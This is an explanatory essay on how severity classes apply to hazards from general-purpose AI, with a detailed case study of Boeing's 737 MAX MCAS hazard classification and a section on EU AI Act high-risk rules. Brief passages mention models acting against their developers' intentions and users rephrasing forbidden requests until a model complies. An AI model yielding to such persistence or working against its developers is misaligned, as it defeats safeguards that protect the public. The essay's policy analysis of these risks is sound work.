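# Assigning severity classes to hazards from general-purpose AI systems

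## Severity classes and why general-purpose AI strains them

A severity class is one of a few ordered grades that engineers, regulators or companies assign to a hazard or system according to how bad the harm could be. Under safety regimes, the class determines how much evidence of safety is required, so it has to be set before anyone can say how much testing is enough. A flaw that could kill people requires stronger evidence than one that could lose someone a few hours of work.

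Assigning severity classes is routine for products with a known use, such as aircraft parts, weapons and medical devices. It is difficult for general-purpose AI models, like the language models behind chat assistants, which can do many distinct tasks and which companies can build into many products. A system is a product built on one of these models, such as a coding tool or a program that answers a bank's customers.

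### Hazard, harm, severity and risk

The basic vocabulary comes from safety engineering. *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), the US Department of Defense's system-safety standard, defines a hazard as a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap, an unplanned event that causes death, injury, illness or damage. For example, a worn lift cable is a hazard, the fall of the lift is the mishap, and the injuries are the harm. Severity is the size of the possible consequences, likelihood is the chance that the mishap will happen, and risk combines the two.

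Severity is how bad the harm from a hazard could be, while risk also takes account of its likelihood, though people often use the terms interchangeably. The Department of Defense sorts severity into four categories. A hazard is Catastrophic if it could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of $10 million or more. Critical covers, for example, injuries that put at least three people in hospital, Marginal covers an injury that causes a lost working day, and Negligible covers anything less severe. Assessors then combine the category with a level of likelihood to get a risk level. A Catastrophic hazard that will probably occur at some time in an item's life is High risk. If the mishap is so improbable that assessors can assume it will never happen, the risk drops to Medium, but the hazard is still Catastrophic. Only eliminating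 the hazard takes the risk below Medium. Other fields use different scales. Aviation regulators grade the failure of each aircraft function, and *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) contains a scale of six harm levels for AI.

The severity class determines how much evidence of safety, and of what quality, a developer or operator must produce before a system may enter use. One well-established form of evidence is the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific operating environment. The British nuclear industry adopted it in 1965 after the Windscale fire. A safety case is expected to be more detailed the more critical, novel and uncertain the system and its context are (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*). American military programmes apply the same idea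 to software under the name "level of rigor". They require deeper analysis and testing the worse the possible mishap is and the more control the software has over it.

The rows below are an illustration of how a three-class scheme could work, and no regime uses exactly these.

| Severity class | Evidentiary bar | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Low: inconvenience or a small loss | The developer's own word | A description of the product, ordinary testing, a way for users to complain |
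| Serious: injury to a few people or a large loss | Documented tests that an outsider could repeat | A list of hazards, results on data kept back from training, monitoring after release |
| Catastrophic: deaths or irreversible damage | A full safety case that independent reviewers accept before use | Independent testing, deliberate attacks by experts, proof that each safeguard works, a named person who accepts the remaining risk |

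Every entry in the right-hand columns depends on the left-hand one. Careful testing against the wrong bar is still testing against the wrong bar.

### A device with one job and a model with many

Habli and colleagues describe a satellite with a neural network that looks for wildfires in its images and sends the location of any fire to a ground station. An assessor can class this system without much trouble. It has two hazards: the emergency services miss a fire, or they go to one that does not exist. Each hazard leads to requirements that engineers can test. The alert service must locate a fire to within 200 metres, report it within three hours of its start, and recognise 95% of the active fires that the instrument captures. It must raise false alarms no more often than the existing service, which averages 52 a month. Assessors may disagree about how bad a missed fire would be, but they know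 which hazard they are classing, because the network only detects wildfires and cannot draft a contract or explain how to make a nerve agent.

This kind of classification depends on a system's intended purpose, which is the use its provider states in instructions, contracts and marketing. The Department of Defense tells analysts to look for hazards in the hardware, the software, the interfaces, the intended use and the operating environment. When those are fixed, the list of hazards is short enough to complete.

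A general-purpose AI model, unlike a task-specific system, has no fixed set of uses to assess for hazards. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) traces this difference to training. Developers train a task-specific system on examples of its task, so evaluators know what to measure and which inputs to expect, and others can reproduce their results. Developers train a language model to predict missing or following words, which gives evaluators no particular task to score. Customers then use the same model for hiring, lending, children's stories, legal drafting and computer code, each with its own harms and laws. The people who adapt the model may not know how developers built it, and the developers may not know how others will use it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term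 "open-ended domains" for settings with too many possible scenarios for developers to anticipate and test them all.

Relying on the intended purpose does not solve this. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) argues that whoever manages the risks of the most capable models must also consider unintended uses and foreseeable misuse. It adds that methods for anticipating misuse are immature and that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios. An assessor classing a general-purpose system by its uses therefore starts without a complete list of them.

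### The worst-case rule

A cautious assessor might respond by classing the system according to the worst thing anyone could do with it. Write U(S) for the set of uses of a system S, and s(u) for the severity of the worst harm that use u could cause, on whatever ordered scale the regime has. The worst-case rule is then:

C(S) = max { s(u) : u ∈ U(S) }

The class of a system, C(S), is the highest severity found among its uses. If somebody discovers a new use v with severity s(v), the new class is the larger of C(S) and s(v), so a new use can raise the class but never lower it. Only the worst use counts, so ten million people using an assistant for recipes do not offset one use that could poison a water supply. The class also does not depend on how likely each use is.

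Some current proposals use rules of this kind. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) sets out a scheme in which a system takes the highest tier indicated by any of four axes, one of which is capability. The maximum is taken over axes rather than uses, but here too, adding a fifth axis could raise a system's tier and never lower it. Even the American military categories contain a small maximum, since any one of the listed outcomes is enough to make a hazard Catastrophic. This causes few problems because the list is short and the analyst applies it to one hazard at a time, but problems arise when the maximum is taken over an endless set.

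*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) describes a draft of the EU AI Act from the Council, which represents member states' governments. Under the draft, general-purpose AI that "may" be used as a high-risk system, or as a component of one, would have had to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, whether or not the user planned to adapt it further. This covered nearly all general-purpose models, because almost any of them may be used to screen job applicants. Providers would have been exempt if they had no reason to expect misuse and their instructions excluded every high-risk use in good faith, so a system's class could have depended on the wording of its instructions.

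### How quickly the top class fills

A small calculation shows the effect of the number of uses. Suppose that each distinct use of a system has a 1% chance of being of top severity, and that the uses are independent of one another. The chance that none of n uses is of top severity is 0.99 multiplied by itself n times, so the chance that the system lands in the top class is:

P(n) = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each use independently has a 1% chance of putting a system in the top class, a system with ten uses has a 9.6% chance of being in that class. The chance is 63% with 100 uses and 99.3% with 500. If the chance per use were 0.1%, a system would still reach 99.3%, but at 5,000 uses.

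The example is artificial in at least two ways. It treats uses as independent, but a model good enough at chemistry to help a pharmacist is also better able to help a poisoner, so whole families of uses tend to be grave or harmless together. This dependence makes the curve climb more slowly than the formula implies, and if all uses were perfectly correlated, the chance would stay at 1% however many there were. The example also treats severity as random, but a given use either could cause a catastrophe or could not. The 1% represents the assessor's uncertainty before looking into it.

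The count of uses is also partly arbitrary. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, consider a language model that translates messages on a social media platform, and ask whether its use is social media, translation, or predicting the next word. Each answer gives a different number of uses. An assessor who split 100 uses into 500 finer ones and still assigned 1% to each would raise the chance of the top class from 63% to 99.3% without any change in the system. To keep the chance at 63%, the assessor would have to assign about 0.2% to each finer use.

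None of these objections changes the direction of the effect. Dividing existing uses more finely leaves the true maximum severity unchanged, and adding a use not already covered can raise it but cannot lower it, however the uses depend on one another. How fast the top class fills is open to argument, but general-purpose models keep gaining such uses as developers and customers connect them to new tools and data.

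### What saturation costs

Saturation occurs when a classing rule puts nearly every system in the top class and so stops distinguishing between them. The first loss is information. In a large group of systems that all follow the toy example, with 100 uses per system, learning whether a system is in the top class provides about 0.95 bits of information on average, close to the one bit from a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. With 500 uses, it provides about 0.06 bits, so a regulator who hears that such a system is in the top class learns almost nothing about it.

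Every system then faces the same evidentiary bar. If the bar stays high, the maker of a bedtime-story generator must produce the same safety case as the maker of an agent that writes attack code. If that proves too expensive, officials come under pressure to lower the bar for every system, including those that warranted a high one. A third possibility is that the paperwork continues without the scrutiny. Habli and colleagues warn that safety cases can become a bureaucratic exercise that does little for safety, a failing identified in the review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in 2006. Producing large numbers of safety cases for the top severity class seems likely to repeat it.

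The classes also stop helping reviewers decide where to spend their effort. If a reviewer has 100 working days and twenty systems, all in the top class, the classes give no reason to spend more than five days on any one system, even if two are far more dangerous than the rest. Adding a higher grade helps only for a while. A system is graded by its most severe possible use, and the set of possible uses is open-ended, so the system moves to the new grade as soon as somebody thinks of a use that belongs there.

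Still, a high bar for everyone may be right. If twenty models could each help a determined group kill tens of thousands of people, all twenty belong in the top class, and spreading them across classes for the sake of variety would misclassify most of them. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposes a similar heuristic, treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it acts against its developers' intentions. Even Wang and colleagues, who mostly oppose rules aimed at the model itself, accept them, but only if regulating the uses is demonstrably impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits of the rule outweigh its harms.

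However, the reply holds only if the worst use is real, and the worst-case rule includes no check for that because it covers every conceivable use. Terrorists can plan a massacre by telephone, so the rule puts the telephone in the top class, yet nobody asks a handset maker for a safety case. Wang and colleagues note that the law is generally averse to holding the makers of general-purpose products with substantial lawful uses liable for what others do with them, and they give telephones and laptops as examples. Telephones can also be left alone because plotters without one have other ways to talk. A system's class should depend on how much risk the system adds. Bengio and colleagues call this marginal risk, the increase in risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Under a rule that took account of it, many uses would be removed from U(S) before the maximum is taken.

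### Three ways to limit the set of uses

Most workable schemes take the maximum severity over only some of a system's possible hazards. They choose those hazards differently, so the same system can fall into different classes depending on whether the assessor goes by capability, deployment context or worst plausible misuse.

Classing by capability considers only the grave uses for which a model is good enough to make a difference. It relies mainly on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that put a model in a higher class. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets these thresholds where somebody with the model would be much better able to do grave damage than somebody with only existing tools. This comparison is based on uplift, which is how much a system improves a person's chance of doing a task compared with the tools they already have. According to *Intolerable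 Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), capability thresholds are the most common approach in AI developers' own safety frameworks. They are appealing because a developer can test a model before release without guessing who will buy it. However, they don't account for the circumstances in which the model is used. A model that explains how to make a pathogen does harm only if somebody hostile has the laboratory and materials to act on the explanation, a point that Habli and colleagues stress. Wang and colleagues add that test scores are often only weakly related to performance on real tasks. Capability thresholds also miss harm from incompetence. Shevlane and colleagues expressly set aside the harm that models do by performing important tasks badly, yet a mediocre model that calculates drug doses could kill patients without approaching any threshold for dangerous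 skill.

The deployment context is who uses a system, for what, and with which tools, permissions and safeguards. Classing by context is the approach closest to ordinary safety engineering. Wang and colleagues favour it for most purposes, arguing that regulation should address a system's function and consequences, not the model's technical make-up. A story generator and a tool that ranks job applicants then fall into different classes even if the same model runs both. But this approach leaves out whatever else the model can do in that setting. Shevlane and colleagues raised this objection to the EU's draft list of high-risk applications in 2023, arguing that a model with sufficiently dangerous capabilities could pose risks even in a domain that looks harmless. Contexts can also change after the assessment, as when a customer retrains the model or gives it access to a payment system. A model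 whose parameters anyone can download has no single context to assess. The description of the context also usually comes from the provider, who has an interest in understating the risks.

Worst plausible misuse is the gravest harm that a realistic actor with stated means could cause with the system. Of the three approaches, this one is closest to the worst-case rule, since it still looks for a maximum but excludes unrealistic attackers. An assessor might specify a chemistry graduate with a rented laboratory and $50,000, and ask what that person could achieve with the system and without it. The result depends heavily on the specification. The class may rise if the attacker has a team and a state budget, and scenarios left off the list are not assessed. Because it is extremely difficult to model every possible scenario, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*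 recommends starting with a limited number of defined ones. It also recommends making thresholds specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would agree on the result. Even a well-chosen list leaves out harm that involves no malicious actor, such as bad medical advice that a well-meaning user follows.

Applying all three and keeping the highest answer means using the worst-case rule again, this time on the answers themselves. A scheme built this way will miss less, since each of the three can catch what the others miss, but it will also fill its top class sooner.

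### The class before safeguards and the class after them

Under any of the three approaches, an assessor must also choose whether to class a system as it would be without protections or as it is with them in place. For AI systems, these protections include training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering out dangerous answers, limiting who gets access, and monitoring what users do. Lowering a class on the assumption that the protections work is called safeguard credit.

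Engineers ordinarily give credit for safeguards. Habli and colleagues describe a drone in which an AI component keeps the flight stable while a separate monitor prevents it from making sudden large changes to the propellers. The monitor reduces the component's contribution to the risk of a collision, so engineers may need to prove less about the component itself. Habli and colleagues also note that a monitor has trouble judging the performance of an image classifier during use, because nothing on board supplies the correct answer for comparison.

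The Department of Defense handles credit for protections by recording a hazard's initial and target risk as separate entries in the same record. Initial risk is the first assessment and serves as a fixed baseline. Target risk is the level the programme manager expects once the protections are in place. The department also ranks protections by how far they should be trusted, with designing the hazard out first and warning labels, procedures and training last. For Catastrophic and Critical hazards, programmes should avoid relying on that last group alone. A language model's refusals are hard to place in this ranking. They are part of the model, like a design change, but users can sometimes get around them, which makes them more like a procedure.

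Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Precautionary classing means placing a model in a higher class because the developer cannot rule out that it belongs there. This class does not take safeguards into account. Whether the safeguards justify release is a separate judgement that needs its own evidence.

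The order of these judgements matters because credit for safeguards can become circular. Suppose a developer adds a filter to a system in the Catastrophic row of the table above and claims that the filter brings it down to Low. If the assessor accepts the lower class before judging the evidence for the filter, that evidence only has to meet the bar for Low, which is the developer's own word. Nobody outside the company then has to test the filter, even though it is the only reason for the lower class. Assessors can avoid this by holding the evidence for a safeguard to the bar of the class the system would have without it.

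## Boeing's hazard class for the 737 MAX flight-control software

Boeing treated pilots as a safeguard when it set the severity class for one piece of flight-control software on its 737 MAX airliner. It assumed they would notice an unwanted movement and correct it within seconds. In 2018 and 2019, false sensor readings activated the software on two flights, the crews lost control, and 346 people died. Official inquiries have traced how Boeing chose the class and who checked it, making this one of the best-documented cases of safeguard credit going wrong.

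### From class to evidence in aviation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, has manufacturers sort failure conditions by severity. A failure condition is a state of the aircraft caused by one or more failures or errors, such as the loss of a control surface. The FAA's current guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), has four severity classes and a grade below them for failures with no effect on safety. Each class limits how often the failure may occur.

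| Class | Effect | Limit on average probability per flight hour | What the manufacturer must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) | Accepted industry practice; no numerical analysis |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work for the crew, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) | A safety analysis showing that the condition is remote |
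| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to be relied on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) | An analysis showing that the condition is extremely remote and will not become catastrophic |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) | An analysis showing that the condition is extremely improbable, and that no single failure can cause it |

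A fleet that flies a million hours a year could have about ten failures a year at the limit for a major condition, but one every thousand years at the limit for a catastrophic condition.

A more severe class also calls for more rigorous development assurance, the FAA's term for planned work to find and correct errors in the requirements, the design and the finished product. Manufacturers use it because nobody can test every state of a complex, interconnected system. The FAA refers them to industry standards for the details, including ARP 4754 for aircraft systems and DO-178 for software. A class that is too low therefore loosens the numerical target, weakens the search for design errors and, if the true class is catastrophic, lifts the ban on single failures.

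Boeing worked under an older version of this guidance, a 1988 FAA circular that was still in force when the agency certified the first 737 MAX in March 2017. The circular already required that the probability of a failure fall as its severity rose, and the FAA expected manufacturers to show this mainly by analysis.

### What the software did

The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, in redesigned housings, which together tended to push the nose up when the aircraft flew at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If that angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing used both aerodynamic changes and software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to address this tendency.

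MCAS moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, to push the nose down. It did this without a command from the pilots, but only while they were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a high reading from either of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors was enough to start it. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on their control columns, but if the reading was still high five seconds after they did so, MCAS moved the stabiliser again. A sensor stuck on a false high reading could therefore activate MCAS repeatedly.

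### Why "major" allowed a single sensor

Boeing's hazard assessment included the possibility that MCAS would activate when it should not. The NTSB found that Boeing classed two such hazards in normal flight as major, including one in which MCAS moved the stabiliser as far as the software allowed. A major hazard is one that should be remote and could reduce control of the aircraft, reduce the redundancy of its systems or increase the crew's workload. Boeing then had to verify that each system supporting MCAS met the requirements for a major hazard and demonstrate this to the FAA.

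Those requirements allowed a system to depend on one sensor if the sensor was reliable enough to meet the numerical target for a major hazard, because the ban on single failures applied only to catastrophic conditions. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel that the FAA convened from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, records that MCAS did not compare readings from different sensors and discard the outlier. The panel did not think the hazard class excused this. In its view, MCAS lacked features that would have limited the effects of a failure to what even a major hazard allows, and Boeing had missed a chance to use well-known fail-safe techniques.

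In its safety assessment, Boeing assigned one MCAS failure a higher class, hazardous, which required a probability of no more than 10⁻⁷. Boeing reached that figure by multiplying the probability of the system failing by 10⁻³, the probability that the aircraft would be in certain parts of its flight envelope (the range of speeds and manoeuvres in which it can fly). The system then needed to fail no more than once in 10,000 hours, a looser limit than the one for a major hazard. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that the 10⁻³ came from a method for choosing flight tests and that using it in this way was not standard in the industry.

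### What the simulator tests included

Boeing based the classification of major on tests in an engineering simulator. Its engineers made the simulated stabiliser move at the rate and for the length of time that MCAS would move it. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column grow heavier and had indications that the nose was going down. They then had to recover. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to evaluate the pilots' response to an unwanted MCAS movement, whatever the cause.

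Because the engineers introduced the movement directly, they did not simulate a failed sensor. On the real aircraft, a false high angle-of-attack reading starts MCAS, sets off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and brings up alerts that the left and right instruments show different airspeeds and altitudes. The tests included neither the stick shaker nor the alerts, and the safety assessment for the stabiliser trim system did not cover them either. Pilots with a failed sensor would face several problems at once and have to work out which one mattered, whereas the pilots in the simulator faced one clear problem.

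Boeing also relied on four assumptions about pilots, which it used for flight controls on all its models. It assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement and could counteract it with the ordinary controls, without a special procedure; that doing so would take no exceptional skill or strength; that pilots would immediately trim away any heavy force on the column; and that trained crews would follow memorised procedures. For a stabiliser that would not stop moving, the memorised procedure included switching off its electric motor with two cutout switches.

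According to the panel, Boeing took "immediately" to mean that a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds, with one second to recognise the problem and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.27 degrees per second, so it would travel a little over one degree in that time, which a pilot could easily overcome. The four-second figure came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which malfunction is coming and what to do about it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported it, and a NASA study of working airline pilots found much longer response times even when the pilots expected the event. The three-second reaction time dates back to at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly.

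### How the class survived a redesign

Boeing first intended MCAS for high-speed manoeuvres. During flight tests, Boeing found that the aircraft also behaved unacceptably near a stall at low speed, and in March 2016 it decided to extend MCAS to deal with this. The chair of the joint panel said MCAS had gone from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

The NTSB reports that pilots re-evaluated the hazards in a motion simulator after this change and that Boeing kept the same hazard class. But Boeing had based its written safety assessment on Revision C of the MCAS requirements, which covered only high speeds. It added the low-speed values in Revision D and certified the aircraft with Revision E. The Joint Authorities Technical Review saw no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the MCAS software after Revision C. Boeing had judged high speed to be the critical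 case. It had also concluded that several unwanted activations were no worse than one, because the crew would return the aircraft to trim after each one.

That last step again relied on the assumption about pilots, this time to dismiss the danger of repetition. At about the time of Revision D, Boeing also made them a weaker safeguard by removing the description of MCAS from the draft crew operating manual, so pilots would not learn from the manual that the function existed.

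Another of Boeing's analyses might have exposed the weakness. It examined how single and multiple failures spread through the whole aircraft, but for the angle-of-attack sensors it considered only the worst combination, in which one sensor fails completely and the other gives a false reading. Boeing already rated that combination catastrophic, so it did not revise the analysis when it added MCAS. The analysis therefore did not cover a false reading from one sensor alone, which takes only one failure. This is a small example of the saturation described earlier, because the worst case was already in the top class and adding a dangerous function could not raise its rating. The panel recommended that the FAA stop accepting a single worst-case scenario in place of all the others.

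### What the flight recorders show

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one throughout the flight. As the nose lifted for takeoff, the captain's stick shaker started, and the left and right airspeed and altitude readings differed. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed it back up, and about five seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. After a pause in which the crew extended the flaps, this cycle repeated more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered every push, but not fully towards the end.

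Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. Its left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees above the right one. The first MCAS movement lasted nine seconds. The captain began to trim against it about 12 seconds after it started, three times as long as Boeing had allowed, and he reversed only part of it. After a second movement the crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, as the memorised procedure required. But the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, and they had to keep pulling on the column to hold it level. The recorder shows two brief nose-up trim inputs about half a minute before impact, which suggests that the crew had switched the electric trim back on. Five seconds later MCAS moved the stabiliser again and the aircraft went into a dive.

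With the switches at cutout, the crew could trim the aircraft only by turning a wheel by hand, which takes more force the faster the aircraft is flying and the further it is out of trim. Members of the joint panel tried Boeing's engineering simulator and found that its wheel did not reproduce that force, so a pilot could not have learned from it whether the task took exceptional strength.

The best evidence for Boeing's assumptions comes from the Lion Air aircraft's last flight before the crash, when a different crew faced the same faulty reading. That crew countered several movements, noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself, and used the cutout switches. The captain switched the motor back on, saw the problem return almost at once, and switched the motor off again. The crew finished the flight on manual trim and landed. Pilots could therefore save the aircraft, but even this crew needed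 several activations and some trial and error. The NTSB, working from the preliminary accident reports, observed that the pilots' responses differed across the three flights and that none matched the assumptions behind the hazard class.

### Who checked the class

The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately accounted for how multiple alerts could affect pilots' responses. Because the FAA allowed other manufacturers to make such assumptions, the NTSB asked it to have the safety assessments of all other US-certified airliners revisited too. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA examine every hazard classed as major that depends on crew action, to see whether it is potentially catastrophic. It also found that Boeing had broken its own design instructions, which were to remove a hazard or build in protection against it before relying on pilots.

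The FAA had little chance to question the class. US law lets the agency delegate certification work to qualified private parties, and Boeing had a unit of about 1,500 people to do it. The FAA office that oversaw them had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers. The agency at first kept the MCAS safety documents for its own review but later delegated that review to Boeing. It received only a summary of the hazard assessment, without the internal sheets that recorded the assumptions, and the summary came too late to influence the design. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted on the FAA's behalf. It believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design, though nobody can test that. The panel did not object to delegation itself, provided the regulator stays engaged.

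The harshest criticism came from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Its report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), blames faulty technical assumptions and a lack of openness at Boeing, along with "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", which it attributes to regulatory capture. The report is partisan, written by Democratic staff for the committee's majority, but it draws on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews.

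Boeing says it followed FAA guidance in making its assumptions, and the investigators largely agree. The NTSB found the four assumptions consistent with FAA rules and the FAA's flight-testing guide. But the FAA let manufacturers assume that pilots would respond correctly partly on condition that they had designed controls and warnings to minimise crew errors, and Boeing had not evaluated how the warnings from a failed sensor would affect pilots. Both Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification complied with the regulations. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure treats that as a reason to repair the regulations, since two compliant aircraft crashed in less than five months.

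### How the credit became circular

If MCAS repeatedly pushes the nose down and nobody corrects it, the aircraft crashes, which is a catastrophic condition under the FAA's definitions. Boeing classed the hazard as major because it assumed that pilots would correct the problem. The company then had to show that the equipment met the standard for a major hazard, but not that pilots would respond reliably enough to meet the standard for a catastrophic one, because the lower class already assumed their response.

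A rough calculation shows how demanding that proof would have been. Suppose that unwanted activation happens at the limit for a major hazard, 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, and that every activation the crew fails to correct destroys the aircraft. If q is the probability that a crew fails, the limit for a catastrophic condition requires:

10⁻⁵ × q ≤ 10⁻⁹, so q ≤ 10⁻⁴

If Boeing had classed an erroneous MCAS activation as catastrophic, crews could have failed to correct it no more than once in 10,000 activations. To show this with 95% confidence from trials alone, ordinary airline pilots who did not know what was coming would have had to correct about 30,000 simulated malfunctions without a single failure. Even that would not have been enough, because a catastrophic condition must not result from a single failure. Boeing would have had to change the design, for example by making MCAS compare the two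 sensors, whatever anyone believed about pilots.

The FAA has since tightened its guidance, but manufacturers may still take credit for the crew's ability to recognise and correct a failure when they set its class. They should not use this credit in place of sound system design. They should check that pilots will recognise the warning and have a reasonable chance of acting in time, and consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all. The FAA does not ask for a figure like q, because it considers it infeasible at present to quantify the probability of crew error. If the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive, manufacturers may assume in their analysis that the crew takes the corrective action. Whether the credit is sound therefore still depends on how realistic the tests are.

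### Where the comparison with AI is weak

MCAS had one function, and Boeing knew when it would operate. Boeing listed unwanted activation as a hazard from the start but misjudged its severity. Someone assessing a general-purpose AI model can make the same mistake and can also fail to list the hazard.

Aviation can also measure failures per flight hour, and a limit such as 10⁻⁵ has a clear meaning because aircraft of one type fly millions of broadly similar hours. Conversations with a chat assistant vary much more. One determined user may rephrase a forbidden request hundreds of times until the model complies, and a failure rate measured on ordinary users would not apply to them.

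Sensor failures are accidental, and the FAA expressly excludes sabotage and similar intentional acts from the outside events, such as lightning and bird strikes, that a manufacturer must consider. For AI systems, deliberate misuse is one of the main reasons for setting a high class. Boeing relied on pilots who were trying to keep the aircraft in the air, whereas the user of an AI system may be trying to defeat its safeguards. Tests with cooperative users would therefore predict how well such a safeguard works even less reliably than Boeing's simulator sessions predicted the behaviour of surprised pilots.

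## The EU high-risk class and general-purpose assistants

The European Union's AI Act classifies a system mainly by the job its provider intends it to do. The maker of a general-purpose assistant, such as a chat program that office workers use to draft letters and summarise files, may never name a particular job for it. Boeing, by contrast, knew what its MCAS flight-control software was for, even though it misjudged how badly the software could fail. In May 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed a way to apply the Act's test to assistants that providers offer for every job.

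### How a system enters the high-risk class

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring, and places the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems among those it allows. To meet the evidentiary bar for a high-risk system, its provider, usually the company that puts it on the market under its own name, must manage its risks throughout its life, check the quality of the training data, keep technical documentation and logs, make human oversight possible, and show that the system is accurate, robust and secure. Other systems have only transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine, or no duties at all. Separate rules cover the underlying general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose a systemic risk.

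The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out two routes into the high-risk class, both from Article 6 of the Act. The product route relies on Annex I, a list of EU product-safety laws that includes those on medical devices, toys and lifts. An AI system enters the class if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires a third party to assess the product.

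The consequences of failure matter on the product route, much as they do in aviation. A component counts as a safety component if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* gives the example of software that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. The software counts even if its provider describes it purely as a way to save energy, because a failure could produce carbon monoxide or cause an explosion or a fire.

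Assistants are more likely to be classed as high-risk through the listed-use route. Annex III lists specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential public and private services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. EU lawmakers judged in advance which uses were serious enough to list, so a provider only has to decide whether its system is meant for one of them. The Commission can add uses to the list, and the Act provides for an annual review of it.

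Suppose I(S) is the set of uses that the provider intends for a system S, and A is the set of uses listed in Annex III. Leaving exemptions aside, S is high-risk by this route if:

I(S) ∩ A ≠ ∅

A single intended use on the list is therefore enough to make a system high-risk, however many harmless uses it also has. Like the worst-case rule described earlier, the Act classifies a system by its most severe use, but it counts only the uses the provider intends rather than every use anyone could make of the system. This gives the provider a large say in the system's class.

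### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

Article 3(12) of the Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use. The provider specifies this use in its instructions, sales and promotional materials, statements and technical documentation. If a provider advertises a product to banks for credit scoring, that use is therefore part of its intended purpose, even if the manual calls the product a writing aid.

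Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from human behaviour, or interaction with other systems, that the provider could reasonably foresee. The listed-use route classes systems by intended purpose, not by worst plausible misuse, so foreseeable misuse cannot make a system high-risk on that route. It matters only after a system is classed as high-risk, when the provider must assess and reduce the risks from foreseeable misuse as well as from intended use.

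The provider has to settle a system's intended purpose before release. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a system can count as high-risk under the Commission's draft before anyone has used it for a listed purpose. If the intended purpose matches nothing in Annex III, the system cannot be high-risk by that route. This test is easy to apply to a tool that only sorts job applications. It is harder to apply to an assistant that can sort applications, mark essays and summarise court files, because its provider may have neither described nor forbidden any of these uses.

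### Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines

The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 to help providers and authorities apply Article 6. In paragraph 11, it asks providers to describe the uses they envisage unambiguously and, if they intend a system for many contexts, to describe those contexts too. Paragraph 12 covers providers of general-purpose systems who do not give these descriptions.

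Under paragraph 12, the authorities would consider a provider's instructions, contracts, terms of service, usage policy, marketing and technical documentation together. If these present the system as broadly applicable across contexts and functions, and do not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission says its intended purpose "will be deemed to also encompass high-risk use cases", which would make the system high-risk. The Commission says this applies especially where high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given the system's capabilities.

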